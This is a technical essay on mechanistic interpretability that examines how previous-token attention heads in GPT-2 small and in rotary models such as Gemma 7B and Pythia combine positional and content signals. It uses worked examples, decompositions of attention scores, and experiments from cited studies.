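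Gibson reports that, in tests on 100 web texts, the approximation typically moved about 5 per cent of a head's attention to the wrong tokens. The six heads tested spread their attention widely. Errors of this size could matter more for a head that depends on the exact difference between offsets 0 and 1.

The kernels in GPT-2 small's first layer fall into three types:

- Local kernels, in L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7, put most of their weight on about the last five tokens.
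- Slowly decaying kernels, in L0H0, L0H1, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9 and L0H10, spread it over roughly the last 50.
- Nearly uniform kernels, in L0H5 and L0H11, give similar weight to the whole text so far.

L0H1 and L0H5 show why the kernel alone does not describe a head. Both attend to copies of the current token, so they have similar content weights. But L0H1's kernel makes it attend more to nearby copies, while L0H5 attends to copies almost anywhere.

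Some models add a number directly to each attention score according to distance, as in ALiBi or Google's T5. The split is much easier for these models because LayerNorm doesn't affect the positional part, and the kernel is the softmax of the added numbers. Rotary models need a different kind of split.

### How a head can skip a token while its kernel stays the same

Suppose a head has a strong positional preference for the previous token, and the input is "Paris, France". The current token is "France", the comma is one place back, and "Paris" is two places back. To use invented numbers, suppose also that the head's token bias lowers the comma's score by 3 points and its token–token term raises the score of "Paris" by 1.5.

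| | "France" (offset 0) | Comma (offset 1) | "Paris" (offset 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position score | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Positional kernel | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Content score | 0 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Content weight | 1 | 0.05 | 4.48 |
| Total score | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Final attention | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The head attends mostly to "Paris" instead of the comma, even though its positional component has not changed. The kernel alone, with 91 per cent of its weight at offset 1, would make it look like a good previous-token head.

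The position scores differ by 3 points, so the kernel alone gives odds of about 20 to 1 for the comma over "Paris", while the 4.5-point difference in content scores gives odds of 90 to 1 for "Paris". Combining them gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 for "Paris". In general, a token at another offset gets more attention than the previous token when its advantage in content score is larger than its disadvantage in position score.

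If the position score at offset 1 had been 10 rather than 4, and the content scores had stayed the same, the comma would have received almost 99 per cent of the attention.

Averaging over many texts could easily hide the skipped token. If content scores like these occurred on one token in 20 and the head otherwise followed its kernel, its mean attention to the previous token would fall only from 0.91 to 0.87.

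Individual tokens also affect the denominator $\sum_m K_{im} C_{im}$ more when the kernel is narrow. Gibson considers this denominator for a fixed query token. If the earlier tokens were independent draws from the same distribution, the variance of their contribution would be the variance of the content weight times the sum of the squared kernel weights. That sum is about 0.83 for the kernel in the example, but 0.02 for a kernel spread evenly over 50 tokens, where unusual tokens mostly average out. Gibson therefore treats the denominators of broad heads as roughly constant within a text, but this approximation does not suit a head that depends on one or two tokens.

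### Later layers

Every previous-token head on Yamagiwa and colleagues' list is in layers 2 to 6, so the six-term split does not apply directly to any of them. By those layers, earlier heads have copied information between positions, and earlier feed-forward networks have transformed token and position information together.

The original position vectors may not survive well enough to use in the same formula in later layers. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied why so much of GPT-2 small's attention goes to the first token, using 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. On average, heads in layers 4 to 11 gave that token 56 per cent of the attention from the second half of a passage. This figure hardly changed when the researchers swapped the raw position vectors of the first two tokens in the output of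 the first feed-forward network, but it fell to 3.5 per cent when they swapped the versions that the network had transformed. At least for this behaviour, later heads use the transformed position signal.

That signal also depends partly on the tokens. Ran-Milo and colleagues passed each position vector through the feed-forward network alone and compared the result with how much the vector changes the network's output when a token embedding is present. The two would match exactly if the network processed tokens and positions independently. Their median cosine similarity was above 0.99 at the first position and above 0.82 at all others.

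The same experiments show that the position-bias term still matters in later layers. Setting the query biases to zero reduced attention to the first token from 56 to 25 per cent. Replacing the first token's position vector with the second position's reduced it to 1.7 per cent, while erasing the first token's embedding made almost no difference. So this large departure from offset 1 is mostly positional, although it depends on absolute position rather than distance. These figures are averages over all the heads in eight layers, so they do not show how any one previous-token head behaves.

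### Splitting hidden states by averaging

We can still separate position from content in later layers if we estimate the position signal from data. Take the vector $h_{c,t}$ at position $t$ of text $c$, for many texts of the same length, and let $\mu$ be the average over all texts and positions. Then define

$$\mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{cvec}_{c,t} = h_{c,t} - \mu - \mathrm{pos}_t,$$

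where $N$ is the number of texts. The position part, pos, is whatever the vectors at a given position have in common across texts. The content part, cvec, is everything else, including the topic of the text, the current token and anything that earlier heads have copied there.

If we leave out $\mu$, the biases and LayerNorm for simplicity, the score for a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ of the same text has four parts:

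$$h_i^T M h_j = \mathrm{pos}_i^T M\, \mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^T M\, \mathrm{cvec}_j + \mathrm{cvec}_i^T M\, \mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{cvec}_i^T M\, \mathrm{cvec}_j$$

They correspond to the four comparison terms in the first layer, with the averaged position signal in place of $p$ and the remainder in place of $e$. Leaving out $\mu$ has some effect, because including it in the query adds $\mu^T M\,\mathrm{pos}_j$ and $\mu^T M\,\mathrm{cvec}_j$, which raise or lower a key's score by the same amount for every query, as a bias does.

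When this split is applied to induction heads in GPT-2, the position–position part accounts for most of the pattern where the heads attend to neighbouring tokens, and the content–content part does where they attend to a copy of the current token or to the token after a copy. This supports a positional account of attention to neighbours, but the evidence is limited to a few representative patterns from induction heads rather than from heads like L4H11.

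The position–position part is also very smooth. In GPT-2, a few low-frequency waves account for more than 99 per cent of it, so its values at neighbouring offsets tend to be close. In more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads, it is highest at the current token for at least 80 per cent of positions. Smoothness helps explain why so many heads favour nearby tokens, but it makes a sharp peak at exactly offset 1 harder to explain, because something else must keep attention off the current token.

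In many heads, $M$ is roughly the sum of a part that acts on the position signal and a diagonal part that strengthens or weakens the match between similar vectors. A negative diagonal is one possible way to reduce attention to the current token, because it would lower the scores of tokens that resemble the current one, and the current token resembles itself most.

Positional kernels for later layers can also be computed by averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts, comparing a query with these average keys, and applying the softmax. This method assumes that the average content is the same at every position. The first few tokens break this assumption, so they are best left out. In GPT-2 small, local kernels are especially common in layers 2 to 4, where most of the labelled previous-token heads are.

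### What an average cannot separate

Averaging over texts can put a purely positional score entirely in the content–content part. Suppose one entry of the hidden state grows in magnitude with position in every text, but is positive in prose and negative in code. If half the texts are prose and half are code, the entry averages zero at every position, so the split assigns all of it to content. But when a head multiplies this entry in the query by the same entry in the key, the signs cancel, and the resulting score depends only on the two positions.

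Content dependence can also be mistaken for position dependence. For example, the number of sentences so far depends on the text but tends to rise with position. Averaging puts the typical count at each position into the position part and leaves only deviations from it in the content part. A head that used this count would then seem partly positional, even though it tracks punctuation.

Averaging works worst for a head that finds the previous token by matching its identity to a record that an earlier head copied. The record at a given position can be "cat" in one text and "dog" in another, so averaging removes almost everything that distinguishes it. The split would then attribute the head's attention to content. If L4H11 works even partly this way, its content–content part could be large even though its attention pattern hardly varies.

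## Removing position information and watching the pattern

The scores of L4H11 and other middle-layer heads are hard to split into position and content, so another approach is to change a head's input and see whether its attention pattern changes. A head that relies only on position vectors should still attend to the previous token when token embeddings are removed, but not when neighbouring tokens share a position vector. A head in one small model does attend to the previous token without token embeddings. GPT-2 small's main previous-token heads, however, still attend to the previous token even when ten positions in a row share a vector.

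### Positions alone and tokens alone

The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines L0H3 in a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. The post compares three kinds of input: position vectors alone, embeddings of random tokens alone, and both together. Since L0H3 is in the first layer, no earlier head can have moved information between positions.

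With position vectors only, L0H3's score for a query at position 8 is highest at position 7, followed by positions 6 and 8, which score roughly the same. After the softmax, position 7 gets almost all the attention. With token embeddings only, the average score is about the same everywhere except at the start-of-text token, which gets all the attention. Scores for individual tokens could still differ from this average. With both, the head splits most of its attention between the start-of-text token and position 7, and positions 6 and 8 get about 0.07 each.

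The token embeddings blur the peak even though they carry no information about order. Normalisation is a likely reason. Suppose position vectors alone give the previous token a lead of 10 points, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. If adding a token embedding doubles the length of each vector, normalisation halves the position part of both query and key. The lead then falls to a quarter, or 2.5 points, and the odds to about 12 to 1. A position-only run can therefore show where the positional component peaks, but it exaggerates its strength in ordinary text.

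Another head in the same layer attends mainly to the token two places back. When the input contains only position information, the head gives that token about 0.59 of its attention, the previous token 0.28 and the token three places back about 0.10. When the input also includes token embeddings, its attention spreads over roughly the last five tokens.

Using position information alone, L0H3 cannot attend to the previous token in one case, from position 1 to position 0. This should rarely matter if position 0 always holds the start token, but induction fails when an ordinary token is there. When a text began with the start token followed by A B, and A appeared again later, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When A was at position 0, the probability of B was 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 7,600 times lower.

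L0H3's attention may not cause this collapse. The information the head copies from position 0 may be unusual, or the induction head may be unable to use it. The comparison also changes two things at once, because putting A at position 0 removes the start token. The post suggests that the model came to rely on a start token because it always had one during training.

An even simpler model can learn to find the previous token from position vectors. In *Sparse attention 4* (2026), Liu trained a single attention layer to output the third token of a four-token sequence, using 30 possible tokens and two-dimensional vectors. The model learned the task approximately, but only with position vectors. The third token's position vector moved to the opposite side from the other three along one direction, and the QK weights came to favour pairs on opposite sides. At the last token, the third token therefore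 gets the highest score, whatever the tokens are. But this task only requires looking back from the last position, so the model learned to find one fixed position rather than to find the previous token from any position.

### Blurring GPT-2's position vectors

GPT-2 small's position vectors have 768 entries each, but three dimensions account for about 90 per cent of their variance. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), Yedidia found that the vectors form a helix in these dimensions, with positions 0 and 1,023 as outliers. In principle, a head could find the previous token by moving one step back along the helix.

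We can test this by replacing each position vector with the average of its group of ten. The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly change. A head that relied only on these vectors would give every token in a group the same score, so at the last position of a group, the previous token would get at most a tenth of the head's attention.

The model's output hardly changes either. One test used a prompt with many requests to repeat a quoted string, each followed by a correct reply. When the last string was "apple orange", GPT-2 gave more than 99 per cent probability to "apple" or a variant of it as the next word. It gave "orange" an equally high probability when the string was "orange apple". Both results held with the averaged vectors, although a correct reply depends on the order of two neighbouring words. Performance starts to break down only when the groups contain around 50 or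 100 positions.

The evidence about attention patterns comes from inspecting 50-token stretches of web text rather than from averages over many texts, so small changes could go unnoticed, but a drop to a tenth of the attention would be obvious. A rough look at the rest of the model suggests that most heads are similarly unaffected, except L0H4 and L0H7. This makes sense because both are first-layer heads, which have to read the original vectors directly, and both attend to only about the last five tokens.

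Averaging in groups is also fairly gentle, since it preserves a token's rough position and removes only the differences between close neighbours. When Ran-Milo and colleagues removed GPT-2's position vectors entirely, attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11 fell from 56 to 10 per cent, so complete removal disrupts much besides previous-token attention.

### How early layers can restore the detail

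If the original vectors no longer distinguish neighbours, L2H2 and L4H11 must get that information elsewhere. The causal mask is one possible source, because it means that a head with broad attention averages over a slightly different set of tokens at each position.

A simple example shows how such averages could undo the blurring. If each position is represented by its number, averaging in tens gives positions 0 to 9 the value 4.5, positions 10 to 19 the value 14.5, and so on. Suppose an early head then averages these values over the last 50 tokens, roughly as GPT-2's first-layer heads with slowly decaying kernels might. Moving forward one place adds a value from the current group and drops one from five groups earlier, which is lower by 50. The average therefore rises by 50/50 = 1 at every step, so neighbouring positions differ again. With groups of 100, the average would be flat for half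 of each group and rise by 2 per step in the other half. This may partly explain why performance suffers with larger groups.

Averages of the content of preceding tokens can also carry position, because neighbouring tokens have nearly the same tokens before them. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* measured this in small transformers by checking, for each token and pair of earlier tokens, whether the nearer of the pair had the more similar vector. Before the first layer, it did about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer of causal attention, the rate was usually above 80 per cent, even in untrained models.

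The causal mask does not fully replace position vectors. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with a causal mask but no position encoding could learn a bias towards the beginning of a sequence, but not towards the end. However, the small transformers without position encodings mostly reached over 90 per cent accuracy on tasks that require position information, such as reversing a string of digits. GPT-2 has an easier problem in the averaging experiment than these models, because it still has coarse position vectors.

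To measure the position signal that later heads receive, we can feed GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times, record the residual stream at a given layer, and subtract its mean over all positions. Because the tokens are identical, the remaining differences must come from position. The choice of token has almost no effect on the result.

At layer 2, this signal is also a helix. It occupies nearly the same three dimensions as the original (the angles between the two spaces are 8 to 10 degrees) but follows a different path. Averaging these rewritten vectors in groups of ten just before L2H2 severely damages its attention pattern, whereas averaging the original vectors had almost no effect. L2H2 therefore does depend on position, but in the form rewritten by earlier layers.

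### Evidence that early heads write position

Adler and colleagues provide more direct evidence that attention heads write position information. They measured how the output of GPT-2 small's heads varies when the query token stays the same but its context changes. In L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7, position accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of this variance. The position signal that each head writes is 0.97 to 1.9 times as large as the original signal and lies mostly in different directions from it.

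To test whether later layers use this signal, they removed the 20 dimensions that carry most of it from the outputs of these five heads and left the original position vectors in place. The model's loss rose by 0.0117 nats (natural-log units of prediction error). Removing the same dimensions from the outputs of other layer-1 heads raised the loss by only 0.0003, and removing random dimensions raised it by 0.0011. The attention patterns of layer-2 heads changed most.

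This supports the claim that early heads write position and later heads read it, but not the idea that the early heads write it by attending roughly uniformly to earlier tokens. Of the five heads, only L1H10 attends widely. L1H2 usually attends to the token just before the query. The other three attend most to the start token at 90 to 100 per cent of positions, and the share of attention they give it changes smoothly along the text. For L1H3, the query's position vector predicts 99.6 per cent of the variance in that share. The start token always contributes the same vector, so the amount of it that the head copies indicates position.

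The paper does not identify the layer-2 heads that read this signal as previous-token heads, and one of its results makes it less likely that they are. Removing the signal hurt predictions of numbers most, then predictions of the first pieces of words, but did not hurt predictions of later pieces. Predicting the third piece of a word often requires knowing the first, so serious damage to previous-token heads should probably have hurt those later predictions too.

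The two accounts also differ on the geometry. The signal measured with repeated tokens stays in nearly the same dimensions as the original, whereas for the five heads, the original's ten main dimensions contain only 0.2 to 18.8 per cent of the position signal's variance. The choice of text may explain some of the difference, since Adler and colleagues used ordinary web text, where heads can behave quite differently than on one repeated token.

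### A slope, a mask and a dip

Before the mask and the softmax, L2H2's scores do not peak at the previous token. Instead, the head finds it in three steps:

1. In the neighbourhood of the current token, scores rise towards later positions.
2. The causal mask removes all the tokens after the current one, which would otherwise score highest.
3. The head lowers the score of any token that matches the current one. The current token always matches itself, so its score drops, leaving the previous token with the highest score.

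The third step is called negative self-attention. L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7 show the same dip at the current token.

The slope is similar to the one that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* found in the first layer, but it arises from the rewritten position vectors. It is more robust than a peak would be. Suppose neighbouring positions are 0.05 radians apart on a circle of radius 1, and the query is a vector of length 1 in the same plane. If the query points at the previous position, that position scores 1 and its neighbours score $\cos 0.05 \approx 0.99875$, a difference of only 0.00125. If the query is instead tangent to the circle at the current position, each step forward adds about $\sin 0.05 \approx 0.05$ to the score, 40 times as much. The size of the difference matters because token embeddings and other information leak into the position dimensions and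 can easily outweigh a small difference.

The whole mechanism fits in one formula. Let $a$ be the slope per position, $b$ the penalty for a match, and $t_i$ the token at position $i$:

$$s_{ij} = a\,j - b\,\mathbb{1}[t_j = t_i]$$

With $r = e^{-a}$, and no repeated tokens in a long text, the previous token's share of attention is

$$A_{i,i-1} = \frac{r}{\dfrac{r}{1-r} + e^{-b}}.$$

Without the penalty ($b = 0$), this is the share a ramp alone gives, with its limit of 0.25. As the penalty grows, the share approaches $1-r$, which can be close to 1, so negative self-attention can explain how these heads exceed 0.25.

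The effect of the penalty depends on which tokens are nearby. The table gives the attention weights for an invented head with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 5$.

| Case | Current token | Previous token | Two back | Earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Penalty, no repeated tokens | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Penalty, previous token matches the current one | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
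| Penalty, token two back matches the current one | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

In "she had had enough", the query at the second "had" matches both its own token and the previous one. The head lowers both scores and attends mostly to "she". If the matching token is two places back, the head lowers that token's score instead of the previous token's, and the previous token gets even more attention than usual. The head can therefore look better or worse at finding the previous token depending on where the repetition falls.

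Negative self-attention comes from comparing content, but it can easily be mistaken for a positional effect because every token matches itself, which produces a dip at offset 0 in every text. When a text has no nearby repeats, the head behaves almost as if position alone had produced the dip. Tests on random tokens tend to miss the dependence on content because neighbouring random tokens are almost never identical.

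With only the positional component, the head would attend mostly to the current token, as in the top row of the table, which is very different from its usual pattern. This still fits well with the evidence from splitting hidden states by averaging, which attributes attention to neighbouring tokens mainly to the position–position part of the score. That part can favour nearby tokens over distant ones, while the comparison of content determines which nearby token the head picks by lowering the current token's score.

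The evidence from averaging came from induction heads, so this reconciliation still needs a direct test on L2H2 and similar heads. Splitting their scores could show whether the dip falls in the content–content part.

### L4H11 and the earlier heads

L4H11 works differently. Before the mask, its scores already have a bright line one place back, instead of a dip at the current token. Its pattern is also much sharper than a slope could easily produce. Even if a penalty completely removed the current token, the slope would have to be about 4.4 points per position to give the previous token 0.988 of the attention, compared with about 0.66 for L2H2's average of 0.485.

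One explanation is that L4H11 aggregates the outputs of earlier, less precise previous-token heads, particularly L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. The reasoning is that a head can easily raise or lower the score of a token that matches the current one, but to favour the previous token it needs information that an earlier layer has moved between positions. This does not hold for every model, since L0H3 in the two-layer model favours the previous token using position vectors alone. Interventions provide better evidence for GPT-2.

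Stopping every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3 visibly disrupts L4H11's pattern, even though the original position vectors are left intact. Averaging the rewritten position vectors in groups of ten does little damage when done just before L4H11, but severe damage when done just before L2H2. These results suggest that L4H11 relies on information carried over by earlier heads, and much less on a fine-grained position signal of its own.

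These experiments do not show what that information is. An earlier head that attends to the previous token may copy its identity, its position or both, and blocking the head's attention removes all of it. L4H11 may attend to a nearby token whose identity matches the copied one. Averaging in groups of ten would leave enough rough position information to favour a nearby match over a distant one. This mechanism could also score highly on Yamagiwa and colleagues' random sequences, where repeated tokens are usually 100 places apart. If so, L4H11 should attend to the wrong token more often when the same word occurs twice within a few places, as "the" does in "the cat and the dog". None of these experiments tests that prediction.

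On a sample of web text, L4H11's otherwise clean pattern breaks where a token occurs twice in a row. On the aggregator account, this happens because the earlier heads lower the scores of both copies and attend further back, so L4H11 receives misleading records. Identity matching could produce the same error, because both copies would match a record of the previous token. The failure is therefore good evidence that content affects the pattern, but not of which mechanism is responsible.

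A further experiment tested whether later layers use L4H11's output for induction. The prompt again asked GPT-2 to repeat quoted strings, and the last string was "ninja turtle pirate". After the model had repeated "ninja", it gave "turtle" a probability of 99 per cent. The intervention made L4H11 copy information from "ninja" to "pirate", as if "pirate" came right after "ninja". When the head's output was also doubled, the model gave "pirate" a probability of 65 per cent and "turtle" 26 per cent.

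Without the doubling, changing L4H11's attention made little difference to the prediction, probably because the earlier previous-token heads still marked "turtle" as the word after "ninja" and the induction heads could read their records directly. On this prompt, L4H11's record can steer induction when amplified, but at its normal strength it is only one of several sources.

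## Rotary models: always-active and conditional parts of the weights

Most newer open models use rotary encoding instead of GPT-2's position vectors, so a head can find the previous token from the rotations of its queries and keys. How positional such a head is depends on how much its queries and keys vary from token to token. In a small rotary model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one part of the weights draws attention to recent tokens almost everywhere, while another responds mainly to punctuation, line breaks and a few common words.

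### Why the additive split fails

Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. In the standard setup, the fastest arrow turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If $\Delta = i - j$ is the offset and $\omega_f$ is the speed of pair $f$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f |q_f|\,|k_f| \cos(\omega_f \Delta + \phi_f),$$

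where $|q_f|$ and $|k_f|$ are the lengths of the two arrows and $\phi_f$ is the angle between them before rotation. The lengths and angles come from the tokens and their context. Position enters only through $\Delta$, inside the cosine, so no term contains position alone. *LLM Biases* (2026) describes the rotary score in much the same way, as a mixture of distance with amplitudes and phases specific to the content.

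Suppose a head has a single pair of dimensions that rotates by 1 radian per token, and the score for one key token at offset $\Delta$ is $4\cos(\Delta - 1)$. This score is 4 at offset 1, 2.2 at offset 2 and −4.0 at offset 4. For a token whose key points the opposite way, the scores at these offsets are −4, −2.2 and 4.0. Replacing the first token with the second therefore lowers the score by 8 at offset 1 but raises it by almost 8 at offset 4. In GPT-2's first layer, the token–token term for a given pair of tokens is the same at every offset, apart from the effect of LayerNorm.

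*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) divides the rotary score into the score that the two tokens would have at offset 0 and the change that the rotation makes to it. This split is exact, but both parts depend on the contents of both tokens. Bento uses the relative size of the second part to measure a head's capacity to respond to position. In four models, the strongest induction heads had little of this capacity, which makes sense because they match tokens at any distance. A high value does not show that a head is positional, because the head may not use the capacity and the change may differ from token to token.

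### Means and deviations

We can still isolate a positional component by averaging. Let $\bar q$ be a head's average query before rotation, over many tokens and texts, and let $\tilde q_i = q_i - \bar q$ be the deviation at position $i$. Define $\bar k$ and $\tilde k_j$ in the same way for keys. Writing $R$ for $R(j-i)$, we get

$$s_{ij} = \bar q^T R\, \bar k + \bar q^T R\, \tilde k_j + \tilde q_i^T R\, \bar k + \tilde q_i^T R\, \tilde k_j.$$

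The term $\bar q^T R\, \bar k$ depends only on the offset. It is the positional component, and its softmax is the positional kernel. Of the other three terms, $\bar q^T R\, \tilde k_j$ changes with the key token, $\tilde q_i^T R\, \bar k$ with the query token, and $\tilde q_i^T R\, \tilde k_j$ with both. All three also change with the offset.

Without the rotation, $\tilde q_i^T \bar k$ would be the same for every key and would cancel in the softmax. The rotation makes this term depend on the offset, so the current token can change the shape of the attention pattern even if every key is identical. For example, if a query is 1.5 times the average query, the term equals half the positional component. All the score differences between offsets then grow by half, which makes the peak sharper but does not move it.

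The averages depend on the choice of texts. If a head's queries drifted steadily from the start of a text to its end, the drift would also count as deviation, even though it is positional.

*TriAttention* (2026) measured how close queries and keys are to their averages, as part of a method for saving memory in long texts. It divided the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives 1 if they all point in the same direction. In Qwen3-8B, this ratio was about 0.98 for mathematics, code and chat, and it was above 0.95 in about 90 per cent of heads. The paper also used the averages alone to predict each head's scores as a function of distance. The correlation with the actual scores averaged more than 0.5 across the heads of three models, and most often lay between 0.6 and 0.9.

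These correlations are lower than a ratio of 0.98 might suggest. At that ratio, if all the vectors have the same length, their typical deviation perpendicular to their mean can still be up to a fifth of that length. When a head's average scores are between 18 and 20 at every offset, this deviation can easily outweigh the differences between offsets. For the first head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.72, so the offset-only term explains roughly half the variance in the scores.

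The test also provides little evidence about previous-token heads, because it compared scores only at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It left out the current token (offset 0), one of the previous token's two closest competitors for attention. A curve could fit the broad trend over thousands of tokens and still be wrong about whether offset 0 or offset 1 gets the higher score.

### A purely positional head built by hand

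If all tokens have the same query and the same key, the deviations are zero and only the positional component remains. *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* (Wendler, 2025) uses this to build a previous-token head by hand. The construction assumes one entry of the residual stream always has the same value. A head that reads only this entry produces the same query and the same key for every token, even though the tokens' residual stream vectors differ.

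1. Set every key to $(1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots)$, so that each arrow has length 1 and points along the first axis of its plane.
2. Set every query to the same vector, but turn each arrow back by the angle it would normally turn in one token.
3. Multiply the queries by a number $\alpha$, which sets how sharp the attention pattern is.

At offset 1, the rotation exactly undoes the turn in step 2, so all the arrows line up. In general, a head with $d$ dimensions has the score

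$$s(\Delta) = \alpha \sum_{f=1}^{d/2} \cos\big((\Delta - 1)\,\omega_f\big).$$

The table shows this calculation for a head with 64 dimensions (32 pairs) in a text of 20 tokens. Here $\alpha$ includes the constant by which models usually divide their scores.

| Offset | Score, α = 1 | Attention, α = 1 | Attention, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 0.59 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
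| 3 | 28.3 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Unlike GPT-2's L2H2, this head keeps its attention off the current token without relying on the causal mask or a penalty for matching tokens. It is purely positional but gives the previous token an average of only 59 per cent of its attention, so a low average is not by itself evidence of content dependence.

The score falls by 1.08 points from offset 1 to offset 2, and the five fastest of the 32 pairs account for 94 per cent of that drop. The slower half of the pairs contributes almost nothing to it because those pairs hardly rotate in one step. But the fastest pair alone would not be enough to single out the previous token. It completes a turn in about 6.3 tokens, so a token six places further back would score 96 per cent as much as the previous one. Somewhat slower pairs are needed to lower the more distant token's score.

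Cheng and colleagues found that token embeddings in the models they studied lie roughly on a cone, so they share a component along its axis. Real models therefore do not need an entry that is exactly constant. In heads that attend mostly to one offset, the query and key weights pick out the shared component. The medium and high frequencies then reinforce each other at that offset, while the low ones contribute little.

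Queries and keys that point in the same direction can still differ in length, so content can still affect the attention scores. In the hand-built head, a key at offset 2 needs to be only 3.5 per cent longer than the key at offset 1 to get the same score, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This margin is small because the slow pairs add a large amount to every score, and a longer key multiplies that amount. If the head used only its five fastest pairs, the key would have to be 26 per cent longer. A previous-token head that avoids low frequencies is therefore much less sensitive to variation in key length.

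### Previous-token heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, used essentially the same construction to prove that a single rotary head can attend to the previous token as sharply as required. They also proved that a head with no position encoding cannot do this alone, because two consecutive copies of a token would get the same score, so neither could receive more than half of the attention.

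They then looked for this construction in Gemma 7B, a Google language model. For each head, they measured the average lengths of the query and key arrows at each frequency, using ten Shakespeare quotations. Most of the length was in the lowest frequencies. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for using the highest frequencies. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous token.

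The paper's own measurements for head 8 show that the scores depend on content as well as relative position, although the paper describes these heads as attending purely by relative position. The table gives the scores for seven tokens in a short text. The last column compares the previous token's score with the largest score possible for a query and key of the same lengths, which they would reach if they pointed in the same direction.

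| Position | Current token's score | Previous token's score | Lead | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 41% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.1 | 45% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 18.9 | 20.4 | 18% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 19.7 | 15.5 | 32% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 14.4 | 35% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 31% |
| 7 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 24% |

If the queries and keys were constant, the previous token would get the same score in every row, but the scores range from 13.7 to 35.3. The shares are also well below 100 per cent, whereas head 5 reaches about 70 to 80 per cent for the current token on most tokens measured. Barbero and colleagues attribute the gap to a rotation by one step being harder to learn. They still regard head 8 as close to their construction, but it is less than half aligned, so it matches the construction only loosely.

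This variation barely affects how the head divides attention between these two tokens. Even the smallest lead, 10.6 points, gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much attention as the other. Head 8 could therefore have a nearly fixed attention pattern without being position-only.

Gemma also has a head that attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In "I'm", for instance, "m" attends to the apostrophe. An apostrophe one place back scores about 7 and the start token about 2, while everything else, including apostrophes further back, has a negative score. High frequencies distinguish the previous position from earlier ones. One very low frequency raises the start token's score and lowers all the others.

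This head is a good example of a key-token term, $\bar q^T R\, \tilde k_j$, that is large at one offset and not at others. Its attention depends consistently on both distance and content. A table of average attention by offset would not show the dependence on content, so the head would appear to attend to the start token and occasionally to the previous one.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, later gave a formal test for the two kinds of behaviour. A head acts positionally on a text if rearranging the earlier tokens' vectors among their positions leaves the score at each position unchanged. It acts symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. The positional condition allows scores to vary with the query token, so it is slightly weaker than the position-only claim. The apostrophe head fails both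 conditions, because moving an apostrophe changes both the score at its old position and its own score.

Urrutia and colleagues applied a version of this test to Gemma-2-2b and found that symbolic heads used low frequencies and positional heads used moderately high ones. The very highest frequencies were associated with nearly uniform attention, which seems to conflict with the findings in Gemma 7B. The difference may come from their method, which averaged attention over blocks of tokens before comparing texts. A pattern that rises and falls every six tokens or so could disappear in the average. For the same reason, their scores are not a sensitive test of attention to the immediately preceding token.

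### Removing the direction from the rotation

Li (*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, 2026) tested more directly whether previous-token heads depend on the rotation. Each pair of rotated dimensions contributes a cosine term and a sine term to the attention score. The cosine term is the same for forward and backward offsets, while the sine term changes sign. Li removed the sine term from one head at a time and measured how this affected the model's ability to continue repeated random sequences, a standard test of induction.

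Removing the sine part should move the peak to the current token, as it does in the hand-built head. Since $\cos((\Delta-1)\omega) = \cos\Delta\omega \cos\omega + \sin\Delta\omega \sin\omega$, only the cosine part remains, which gives that head scores of 30.9 at offset 0, 30.2 at offset 1 and 28.3 at offset 2 when $\alpha = 1$.

In each of the three rotary models Li tested, the most damaging removal was in one of the two strongest previous-token heads. Removal in Pythia-410m's L5H2, which gives the previous token 0.95 of its attention on Li's test, raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. The loss rose from 0.56 to 1.11 for L1H11 in Pythia-1.4B, and from 0.30 to 0.91 for L14H26 in Llama-3-8B. In L5H2, the attention peak at the previous token flattened. The Pythia models rotate only a quarter of each query and key. Li left the other three quarters unchanged, but they could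 not make up for the removal.

This is good evidence that these particular heads use the direction of the rotation to find the previous token. But removing the sine part from the other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect on induction, probably because several heads can do the same job. These results also concern only the part of the score that changes with direction, and content could still affect how much that part raises each token's score.

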